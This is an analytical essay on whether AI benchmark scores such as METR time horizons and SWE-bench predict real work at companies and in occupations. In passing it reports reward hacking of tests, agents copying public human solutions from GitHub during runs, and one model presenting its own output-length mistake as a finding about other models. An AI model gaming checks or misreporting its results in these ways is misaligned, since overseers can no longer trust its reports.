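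At least one ability, learning from experience, had hardly risen by the summer of 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests this ability by having models play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly. Epoch found little evidence that the models learned from playing. The same newsletter reports that the best model scored 56% on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models work alone, in some cases for weeks, to rebuild existing programs, some with tens of thousands of lines of code. A person who could do that programming would normally also get better at the game with practice, but in these models programming skill was not a fair sign of the ability to learn the game.

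Computer use may have improved a great deal since METR's study, which covers models that are now more than a year old. The row in the table shows how large the gap between two kinds of computer work can be, but it is a poor guide to the size of the gap today.

The survey by Mertens and colleagues covers part of management and nursing, the occupations METR listed as missing in 2025. People with experience of the work accepted 56% of the answers to management tasks and 64.9% of the answers to healthcare practitioners' tasks. All the tasks could be described in a prompt and completed in writing, which would include a nurse's discharge notes but exclude lifting a patient out of bed or calming a frightened one.

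## What automatic scoring leaves out

A program can check that a nurse's discharge note lists every medicine with the right dose, but not whether a frightened patient will understand it. METR's time horizons and SWE-bench scores both come from the first kind of check, so an agent can do better on both without improving at anything the checks don't measure. Its code may pass the tests and still be poor. Skill at work that a program can score may also fail to carry over to work that only a person can judge.

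### Messier tasks

METR scores a task's messiness by giving it one point for each of 16 features, such as an unclear goal or a need for coordination. This score captures part of the difference between METR's tasks and ordinary work.

In an invented example, one programmer has to write a function that sorts a list of dates, and has examples of the correct output. A manager asks another programmer to "make the checkout page less annoying before the sale". The second programmer has to find out what annoys customers, agree on a change with the designers, and wait for customers' reactions to learn whether it worked. The second job would earn at least three points, even if both took an afternoon.

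Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks than on clean tasks of the same length. But a program scores even the messiest tasks, so the comparison can't show how the results would change without automatic scoring. Measuring that requires scoring the same work twice, once by a program and once by a person reading it.

### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) did this with 18 changes that users or developers had requested in two open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with about eight million lines of code, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool with about 100,000 lines. The projects' maintainers, who decide which changes go in, had spent 20 minutes to four hours on each change, with an average of 1.3 hours.

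An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, attempted the same changes. It saw the request but not the tests that the human author had written for the finished code. METR ran those tests on the agent's work. Its staff then read one attempt per task and judged whether the maintainers could merge it (add it to the project) without much more work.

The agent passed the tests in 38% of its runs, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand, and none was ready to merge. This is what they found wrong:

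| Problem | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The last column covers only four submissions, so each one accounts for 25 percentage points. Still, METR could learn little from passing tests about anything except the main function, and even that had a fault in one of the four submissions that passed.

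One of the requests asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting any character that is stored as several codes, such as the family emoji. The human author wrote 26 tests, including one that can check whether this emoji stays whole. The agent's version listed every character boundary in the text before it started, while the human version stopped as soon as it reached the end of the piece. The agent also added input checks that the human author had left out. The tests could not check whether such code suits the rest of the library, which a maintainer would have to judge.

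METR estimated that submissions that passed the tests would need 26 minutes of human work on average before they could be merged, about a third of the time the maintainers had taken to do the whole job. The average for all 15 submissions was 42 minutes. These are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code, but they suggest that the agent did a useful part of the work and left some that the score doesn't measure.

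The result is consistent with METR's time horizon for the model. With a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes and the usual steepness, METR's curve predicts about 44% success on 1.3-hour tasks, and the observed 38% is well within the margin of error. The time horizon gave a good idea of how often the agent would pass the tests, but it would have badly misled anyone who used it to predict how often the agent would produce finished work.

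Both projects are large and have strict standards, while a program that a scientist writes for an afternoon's analysis needs much less documentation. METR also used a basic agent and spent only a few hours on its instructions. Reminding an agent about missing documentation is easy, but all 15 submissions had at least three of the five problems.

### What maintainers would merge

METR's staff do not run those projects, and 15 submissions is a very small sample. METR (2026) addressed both weaknesses in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, published in March. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems and came from five models, all since superseded: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet,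 Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each change. It asked them to review as they normally would but to overlook missing tests, an allowance that favored the AI. It also gave them 47 of the original human changes, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of these.

That figure suggests that human judgment is inconsistent. The maintainers thought the human changes were on average 90% of the way to being ready, so many of their rejections must have been over details on which another maintainer might have disagreed. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%. If the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 50%.

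After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their changes than when the benchmark's tests did. Without it, the difference was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. A SWE-bench score of 60% therefore does not mean that a model can resolve 60% of a project's open problems without help.

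METR notes that this is not a fixed limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might also remove many of the complaints about style. The study is therefore better evidence of how to interpret the benchmark than of how well the agents could do with a reviewer's feedback.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes differed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more changes that passed without properly fixing the problem. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many changes went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Opus 4 was in code quality, which the tests do not measure.

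The tests could not reliably rank two models released within a few months of each other, even for the same work on the same problems, though they did much better with models a year apart. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 problems and Claude Opus 4 passed on 60, but the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Claude models. Leaving GPT-5 out of the calculation reduces the average gap between tests and maintainers from 24 points to 21, which implies that GPT-5's own gap was about 39.

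### Faulty tests and public answers

A test can also fail good work. OpenAI explains how this happens in benchmarks built from open-source projects, including SWE-bench Verified. Contributors and maintainers often discuss a problem at length before agreeing on a fix, and the original description isn't meant to stand alone. The tests that come with the fix are specific to it, so they may reject another solution that works just as well.

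Suppose users ask for a warning when a file is missing. The programmer who originally added the warning worded it "File not found", and the test checks for exactly those words. An agent whose program prints "No such file" has done what the users asked but fails the test. More programming skill would not help it pass, because it would have to guess the original wording.

To check whether the tests rejected valid changes, METR gave the maintainers 31 changes that had failed them. These covered 27 problems, and the maintainers found a wrongly rejected change in only one. That suggests such mistakes are uncommon in the three projects, but with so few problems the true rate could be as high as 19%. Tests that are too lenient raise the scores of models that write careless code, while tests that are too strict cap every model's score. Near that cap, a model can gain a few points by matching the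 original author's choices more closely, which has little to do with its ability.

A model can also pass the tests by copying a public answer. The fixes in SWE-bench have been on the internet for years, so a model may have seen them during training or may look them up during a run. In several runs of METR's August 2025 study, the agent found the human author's solution on GitHub, the website that hosts the projects. METR identified these runs by reading their records and excluded them. A benchmark that only checks whether tests pass would have counted them as successes.

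Faults like these make the scores less accurate, but researchers can repair a bad test or block access to a website. OpenAI notes that such flaws have recently become easier to detect. A larger problem is that companies also train their models on tasks with automatic checks, and these repairs don't fix that.

### Training on answers that a program can mark

Much of the recent progress in code and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The "reward" is a mark, and it is "verifiable" because a program can work it out, for instance by running tests or comparing an answer with the correct one. In a common version, the training goes like this:

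1. The model attempts the same problem several times.
2. A program gives each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in attempts that scored above the group's average, and less likely to repeat what it did in the others.
4. The process repeats with many other problems.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average mark is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. Those differences set how strongly the training encourages or discourages each attempt. If all eight attempts fail or all succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a large supply of problems that the model can sometimes solve and that a program can always mark.

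If one of the two successful programs is short and well documented and the other is hard to follow, both still get a 1, and the training encourages both equally. This fits what METR saw in August 2025, when changes that passed the tests lacked documentation about as often as changes that failed. METR also warned that pushing up automatic scores may encourage reward hacking, since a program that exploits flaws in the tests gets the same score as one that does the task.

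A language model could mark answers that no ordinary program can. METR wrote in the same study that if this worked on a large scale, the gap between tests and human review would be less likely to be a lasting barrier. If the judge is right 70% of the time and its mistakes are random, good answers earn 0.7 on average and bad ones 0.3, so training still favors good answers, though less strongly than with a perfect judge. Mistakes that follow a pattern do more harm, because a judge that scores long answers too highly will train a model to write long answers.

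The growth claim depends on how far the effects of this training spread to work that no program marks.

### Where progress sped up and where it did not

The cleanest test of transfer would use two copies of the same model. Researchers would train one copy on programming exercises, leave the other unchanged, and have lawyers compare the contracts each one drafts. Comparing released models is a much cruder test, because companies change many things at once between models.

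The pattern of recent progress gives some support to the skeptics. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but it did not speed up in the same way on WeirdML V2, a machine learning benchmark on which models have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that this is because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working without such tools. Machine learning problems are similar to ordinary programming, so if gains don't extend to them, one would hardly expect gains to extend to law. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of results from before the new training methods, too little to detect a change of pace reliably.

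The survey of ordinary occupations by Mertens and colleagues supports the view that coding benchmarks track general capability. Newer models improved by similar amounts in most groups of jobs, even though most of the work can't be scored automatically. But companies could also have produced those gains by improving their models in each field separately.

In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) found that agents could finish projects that take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, such as rebuilding existing software, finding security holes and making programs run faster. Agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, acting without being noticed and predicting what an adversary would do. The last two skills are part of security work, as is finding holes, so agents' ability can differ sharply within a single field. An agent can test a suspected hole immediately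 by trying to get in, but it has no immediate way to check a prediction about what defenders will do next week.

METR's tests of Anthropic's Mythos models show the same contrast. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Both are mistakes about what to aim for, which is already set when a task is scored automatically.

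By September, METR (2026) was using a wider mix of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1. One was a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, scored by time. In another, called Sunlight, the model had to carry out open-ended research and write a report. In November, METR's summary for Claude Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026) described the model as a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1, but only "on verifiable tasks". METR based this mainly on the speed competition and information from Anthropic. It thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

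OpenAI has reported a similar gap internally. According to Newsroom America, its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on those in METR's original collection. The employees' tasks are harder to do as well as harder to verify, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the difference in verifiability.

### METR's judgment tasks of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues addressed the problem more directly in METR's November 20 update, which includes tasks that depend on judgment and are relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America describes two of these tasks in its summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

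In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The task was well chosen because those researchers design evaluations for a living. A program can check that an evaluation runs, but it can't determine whether the evaluation is worth running. A good evaluation has to be hard enough to separate the best models, be difficult to cheat on, and measure something that people need to know.

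METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but the same article reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. The likeliest explanation seems to be that the models have improved enough in a year to meet METR's minimum standard, but not enough to produce designs its staff would use.

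How bad it is for AI designs to fail review depends on how human designs would fare. Maintainers of projects in SWE-bench rejected almost a third of the human-written changes they reviewed, though their projects had previously accepted all of them. Researchers also discard many of their own ideas. If METR's staff would find only one in 20 of their colleagues' first drafts useful, a run of AI failures would mean much less than if they would find half useful.

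In the other task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. This sounds very much like Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a benchmark that METR had already used on Mythos 5.1 in September. A team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, created it. According to Epoch AI, LMCA contains 560 short texts that each take a position on a question in philosophy, decision theory or AI safety, along with 1,461 arguments against those positions. Experts gave the arguments 2,140 ratings. The model rates the same arguments, and its score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts'.

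A model's scores correlate highly with the experts' if it rates the same arguments higher, even if its scores differ from theirs. If an expert gives four arguments 2, 4, 6 and 8 points, a model that gives them 5, 6, 7 and 8 has a correlation of 1, because its scores have the same order and the same relative spacing. A model that swaps the middle two, giving 5, 7, 6 and 8, has a correlation of 0.8.

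When there is little evidence and no practical way to check an answer, people have to rely on argument. They rarely agree on the answers to such questions, but they can agree that one argument is better than another. Anthropic gives this as the reason for measuring what it calls conceptual reasoning on its Alignment Science Blog, where it presents LMCA, two related benchmarks and an index that combines all three. Much of the work of making advanced AI safe involves such questions, and Anthropic says models are typically worse at tasks they can't verify by experiment or mathematics.

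The experts' ratings are an imperfect standard. At least 782 of the arguments, more than half, must have only one rating, so those ratings depend heavily on one person's taste. Suppose two experts' ratings have a correlation of 0.5 because each reflects both the argument's quality and the expert's own preferences. A judge who rated only quality would have a correlation of about 0.71 with either expert, higher than the experts have with each other. Noise in the ratings therefore prevents even an ideal judge from getting a perfect score, but it doesn't explain why a model would do worse than people do.

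LMCA also makes it less clear which work a program can check. Once the experts have given their ratings, a program can score any number of models against them. A company could also use similar ratings to train a model to judge arguments better, then have it mark other models' essays during their training. If this worked, reinforcement learning could extend to fields that now lack a reliable signal. Models still do worse than people on LMCA, which is a reason to doubt that they can do such marking well yet.

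### Does the gap close with time?

People who trust METR's chart can accept all of these results and reply that the softer skills are behind but may be improving as fast as the ability to write working code. METR raised this possibility in August 2025, when it saw agents make decent but incomplete progress on documentation, formatting and other such requirements. The improvement in code quality from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits this explanation, as does the rise in METR's ratings of evaluation design.

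The maintainers' study allows a rough estimate of the delay. The share of problems on which the models passed the tests rose by about 28 percentage points a year from the oldest of the five models to the newest. METR estimates that the maintainers' adjusted scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, at about 19 points a year. At that pace, the maintainers' scores would take about 15 months to close the average gap of 24 points.

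Fifteen months was a long time at the speed of recent progress. If time horizons double every 131 days, it amounts to about three and a half doublings. If the same delay applied to METR's chart, a model with a two-hour time horizon on tests would have a horizon of about 11 minutes by the maintainers' standard.

If the maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than the test scores, the delay would also be growing, but METR calls its evidence for the slower rise weak. The difference is 9.6 points, with a standard error of 5.5, and leaving out GPT-5 reduces it to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores. The data are compatible with a gap that widens, stays the same or slowly closes, so they don't settle whether the delay is growing.

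Progress on judged work is also harder to track over time. METR points out that maintainers may change their standards as agents write more of the code they review. Repeating a judged test means paying the judges again, and different judges may be stricter. The step from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" can't be converted into doublings, so nobody can tell whether evaluation design improved faster or slower than software did in the same year. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

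Some of the softer standards might stop mattering before models meet them. For example, people need documentation partly because they forget why they wrote something, and an AI that can reread a whole project in minutes may need less of it. In August 2025, METR thought this somewhat unlikely, because clear and well-tested code becomes more useful as a project grows, whoever maintains it. Speed and memory are also much less likely to make good judgment unnecessary than good formatting. A faster AI that remembers more still has to choose an evaluation worth running, and so far METR's staff have not wanted any of the evaluations that AI has chosen.

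## Does benchmark success carry into real work?

METR's curve predicts that an agent with a 50% time horizon of a working week will finish about nine in ten tasks that take a person two to four hours. A working week is roughly the time horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra in November 2026. An employer can test this by giving agents real jobs and counting how many they finish. Several groups have run similar tests, and most found that agents performed well below what the benchmarks suggest.

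### METR's trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features, on large open-source projects where they had worked for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

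The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and after the study they thought it had saved them 20%. In fact, the jobs took 19% longer with AI. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect may have been small, but AI is very unlikely to have saved time.

Time horizons would have suggested a better result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour, and the jobs took the maintainers about two hours on average, so METR's curve predicts that an agent could do roughly a third of them alone. But METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take people who are new to the code. On METR's own code, contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, so a maintainer's two-hour job could count as 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale. On jobs that long, the same model would succeed only 4% to 12% of the time, and a developer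 could easily spend more time writing instructions and checking the work than the occasional success saved.

The slowdown did not last. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter of 2025–26, describes new data suggesting that more recent models materially speed up developers. In the follow-up study, developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less. Both margins of error include no effect, but METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part or withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most.

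Suppose a developer has ten jobs that each take an hour without AI. AI cuts four of them to 20 minutes and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 27% of the total time. If the developer keeps two of those four jobs out of the study, the measured saving falls to 17%. If the developer keeps out all four, it falls to zero, although the tool is as useful as before.

Developers had also begun running several agents at once, which makes it hard to say how long any one job took. If someone supervises three agents for an hour and gets three finished jobs, the time spent on each could be counted as 20 minutes or as an hour. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable and is exploring alternatives, including automated analysis of the records coding agents leave.

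The first trial is still a good reason to be cautious about people's own reports, such as surveys in which AI companies' staff say how much faster they have become. Experienced programmers in the trial misjudged the effect of AI on their work by 39 percentage points and got its direction wrong.

### Research tasks delegated at OpenAI

OpenAI studies how coding agents perform when its researchers give them ordinary work, and doesn't ask anyone to work without AI. Its latest figures are in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents finished without human intervention 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

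The table compares OpenAI's figures with the success rates that a METR curve of the usual steepness predicts for an agent with a 40-hour time horizon.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Prediction for a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 91% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 84% |

The October results are far below the prediction, but the improvement since March is close to METR's trend. The log-odds of success rose by about 1.05 for the shorter tasks and 1.28 for the longer ones. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the log-odds would rise by about 1.17 in seven months. Taken at face value, OpenAI's figures count against the level claim even within AI research, but they fit the growth claim there fairly well.

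How strongly these results count as evidence depends on how OpenAI judged the tasks. OpenAI described its approach in a September report with the same main title. An AI classifier examines each session and decides whether the agent succeeded. The length of a task is an estimate of how long a person would take, not a measured time. OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain. It updated the method for the November comparison, so some details may differ.

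Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the reported success rate. If 40 of 100 sessions succeed, 47 fail and 13 are unclear, the reported rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 53%, depending on how many of the unclear sessions succeeded. A classifier may also count work as successful that the researcher later throws away, much as code that maintainers would reject can pass software tests.

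The phrase "without human intervention" makes the standard stricter. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one intervention. If that held in March, when agents completed 13% of such tasks alone, they would have completed more than 26% if intervention had been allowed. This partly explains why OpenAI could say in September that it had built an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, while the November success rates count only tasks completed without human intervention.

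Success also varied a great deal across kinds of technical work at the same company. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help in an estimated 79% of cases when they monitored training runs for problems, but in only 25% when they wrote code for running models and serving them to users.

### When people change what they delegate

That difference between kinds of work makes the trend harder to interpret. If half of the delegated tasks were monitoring and half were serving code, agents would succeed at 52% of them overall. If researchers then delegated four monitoring tasks for every one of serving code, the rate would rise to 68% even if the agents had not improved. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assigned. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that better models and better choices about what to delegate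 could both explain the increase.

Researchers could also have made the agents look worse by giving them harder tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) looked at individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of the year. These users were outside OpenAI, but the company's own report from September describes a similar move toward longer and higher-level tasks. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because people may also give agents harder three-hour tasks than they used to.

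The selection problem in OpenAI's data differs from the one in METR's trial. Developers excluded the work that suited AI best from the trial, which made AI look less useful. OpenAI's data lack the work that researchers did not delegate. High-level planning, for instance, was still a minimal part of what agents produced in August. If researchers mostly keep for themselves the tasks they expect agents to fail at, the success rate on all research work would be lower than the reported one.

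OpenAI's researchers evidently still find the agents useful. In a company survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. In interviews, though, researchers complained about "AI slop" and criticized the agents' research judgment. The survey answer is hypothetical, and METR's trial shows how wrong such impressions can be. But a tool that fails at half of its tasks can still be worth having if the failures do little harm. More than two thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, so one failed attempt need not hold anyone up.

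### What Google and Anthropic measured

Google has also measured how long a task its agents can complete on work inside the company. Using figures from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, Naam calculates an 80% time horizon of about nine minutes, compared with about 12 minutes at OpenAI. Consistent with this, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but says that some components are becoming automated while people remain involved.

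Anthropic uses a measure that can't be compared directly with either. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by the human working time they represent and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

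An agent that did most of the work on a task but needed one correction could lead the task by Anthropic's definition and fail it by OpenAI's. Conversely, an agent that finishes many small, precisely specified jobs without help might lead very little of the research. Comparing Anthropic's 26% with OpenAI's 46% therefore doesn't show which company's agents are better.

### Naam's comparison

Naam has made the most direct attempt to compare benchmark results with work inside AI companies. His argument goes like this:

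1. Time horizons rise with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so a model's ECI score can be converted into an estimated time horizon.
2. OpenAI and Google have published data from which one can estimate how long a task their agents complete 80% of the time on actual work.
3. If benchmarks were a good guide to real work, the two time horizons would be similar.
4. They differ by a factor of 30 or more, and the difference is growing, so forecasts based on METR's chart are badly misleading about both present ability and future growth.

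Naam gives several versions of the ratio, all at 80% success:

| Time horizon compared with in-house work | Ratio to OpenAI's | Ratio to Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred from the ECI for matching models | 33 | 41 |
| From the original AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Inferred from the ECI for the frontier on September 1 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

AI 2027 is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, in which AI automates AI research within a few years. Its ratios have more to do with that forecast than with METR's measurements. The last row compares each company's work with the best model available anywhere, so part of the ratio could reflect another company's lead. The first row is the fairest test of benchmarks because it compares similar things.

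A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which amounts to a delay of 18 months at one doubling every 3.6 months.

### Are the benchmark horizons just extrapolations?

One reply to Naam is that nobody measured the long time horizons in his comparison. They were converted from ECI scores using a relationship fitted to older models, and METR's tasks were already too easy to give precise results early in 2026.

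The conversion is uncertain. When Epoch AI launched the index, about five points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon, so a ten-point error would change a time horizon fourfold. But the conversion would have to be wrong by about 25 points to remove a 33-fold gap, which is more than the 20 points Epoch set between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

METR's November update provides another check. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% time horizon of 40 hours and the usual steepness, its 80% time horizon is about eight hours, or 40 times the 12 minutes at OpenAI. The human times behind the 40 hours are mostly estimates, and the steepness is an assumption, but this calculation doesn't use the ECI and gives a gap of about the same size. Extrapolation is therefore a good objection to the 26.7 hours in the last row of the table but a weak one to the first row.

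Estimating the in-house horizons also requires extrapolation, because the shortest tasks in the November data for which OpenAI's success rates are given above take two hours, and agents succeed at fewer than half of them. Drawing METR's kind of curve through the two October figures, with each band placed at its geometric middle, gives an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes, which is close to Naam's 12. If the success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the result would have been 28 minutes.

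### What if some of the tasks are impossible?

Benchmark designers try to include only tasks that can be solved. In real work, a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, speed up code that can't be made faster, or use a file it has no permission to open. Naam lists such impossible tasks among the criticisms of his post.

Impossible tasks shorten an 80% time horizon far more than one would guess. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's usual curve, that shortens the 80% time horizon by a factor of five. If 19% are impossible, the agent must succeed at nearly 99% of the others, and the horizon shrinks by a factor of 32, almost as large as Naam's ratio for OpenAI. At 20%, the agent must succeed at every possible task, and above 20% it can't reach 80% overall.

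Nobody outside the companies knows what share of the tasks is impossible, so the ratio of 33 can't reliably measure how far agents fall short. But the objection doesn't show that benchmark success carries into real work. If 19% of tasks were impossible, an agent with a 40-hour time horizon should still finish about 74% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and OpenAI's agents finished 46%. Impossible tasks would explain that result only if they made up about half of everything OpenAI's researchers delegated.

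Giving people a sample of the same requests would allow a better comparison. METR excludes failed human attempts when it calculates task lengths, while OpenAI's success rates count every clear failure, no matter who caused it.

### Selective delegation and the time of insiders

The third objection is that staff choose which tasks to give to agents, which could bias the in-house time horizon in either direction. If researchers delegate only tasks they expect agents to complete, the measured horizon will be too long, and the true gap will be even larger than Naam calculates. But researchers with spare agents may also try tasks that will probably fail, such as an overnight attempt with a one-in-five chance of success, and each failure shortens the measured horizon. A company could find out which effect is stronger by assigning tasks to agents at random, though METR's experience suggests that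 staff would resist.

Whose time is counted may explain more of the gap than any of these objections. METR measures a task by how long it takes a capable outsider, but an estimate of how long one of OpenAI's tasks would take "a human" could easily refer to an employee who knows the code. If so, the difference between METR's contractors and its maintainers, who were 5 to 18 times faster, would reduce the 33-fold gap to a factor of between two and seven.

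The comparison at 50% success supports the same conclusion. The curve through OpenAI's two October figures gives a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 13 minutes, and 40 hours is 18 times that. METR's chart and OpenAI's data could then both be right but use different units.

### Is the gap growing?

Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts had predicted. If he is right, the gap is more than a fixed delay.

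OpenAI's figures for March and October give two different answers, depending on the success rate one asks for:

| Horizon calculated from OpenAI's two bands | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% time horizon grew somewhat more slowly than METR's, while the 80% time horizon barely grew. The agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length and widened the gap between the two horizons. With only two points for each month, the flattening could be an artifact of rounding or of the new method. It could also occur if a fixed share of requests failed for reasons unrelated to the agents' skill, since better agents would then gain little on tasks where they already did well.

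So Naam has good evidence that agents are becoming dependable more slowly than the forecasts imply. His evidence that their ability is growing slowly is much weaker, because the share of two-to-four-hour tasks they finish alone doubled in seven months. Dependability matters to a company that wants to leave agents unsupervised, but growth in ability matters more to a forecaster who wants to know when agents will manage harder research. The main reason for doubt about that growth is that the choice of tasks has changed.

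### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

AI research is still close to the software tasks on METR's chart. Epoch AI ran a broader test, using the work of its own staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first results, from October. Six leading models attempted tasks in five categories, including designing graphics and planning research projects. They had to find the relevant background and use the same kinds of tools as the staff. Epoch judged the results against lists of requirements that it would apply to an employee.

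The two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would hand a task over to AI once models met 100% of its requirements, and it would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if a person had submitted it. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements. For example, they could propose promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

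In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other models but set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The code presumably ran without trouble, but a competent colleague would have asked why so many answers were missing.

Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to work from but still produced a chart cluttered with information, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. In general, the models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples.

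Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees, including the two in the title, which have the highest scores on Epoch's index. Leading on a broad set of benchmarks was therefore not enough to do these jobs acceptably. The failure of all six doesn't show whether the models rank in the same order on these jobs as on the index.

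Epoch's staff set the test's tasks, wrote the requirements and judged the results, and a research organization that studies AI is not a typical employer. Epoch also removes a task once models can do it. It dropped one that involved making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. With such tasks removed, models will keep failing everything left in the test, even while they take over more of the work.

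Still, the result suggests why high scores can coexist with little automation. If a job has ten independent requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten in only 1.3% of its attempts. Real requirements aren't independent, so the true figure would usually be higher, but a model can still meet most of a job's requirements and almost never deliver work that needs no repair.

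### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two larger tests of paid work, published within weeks of each other in 2025, seemed to contradict each other. One of them, OpenAI's GDPval, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy, including nurses, lawyers and financial analysts. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Other professionals compared the AI's result with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model when GDPval launched, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%.

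The Remote Labor Index comes from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. It tests AI agents on 240 paid freelance projects from 23 fields. Reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at launch met this standard on only 2.5% of the projects, as a reader noted in a comment on Hong and colleagues' summary.

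GPT-5 won or tied 38.8% of its comparisons on GDPval but completed 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Both results come from the same model, so differences between models can't explain the gap.

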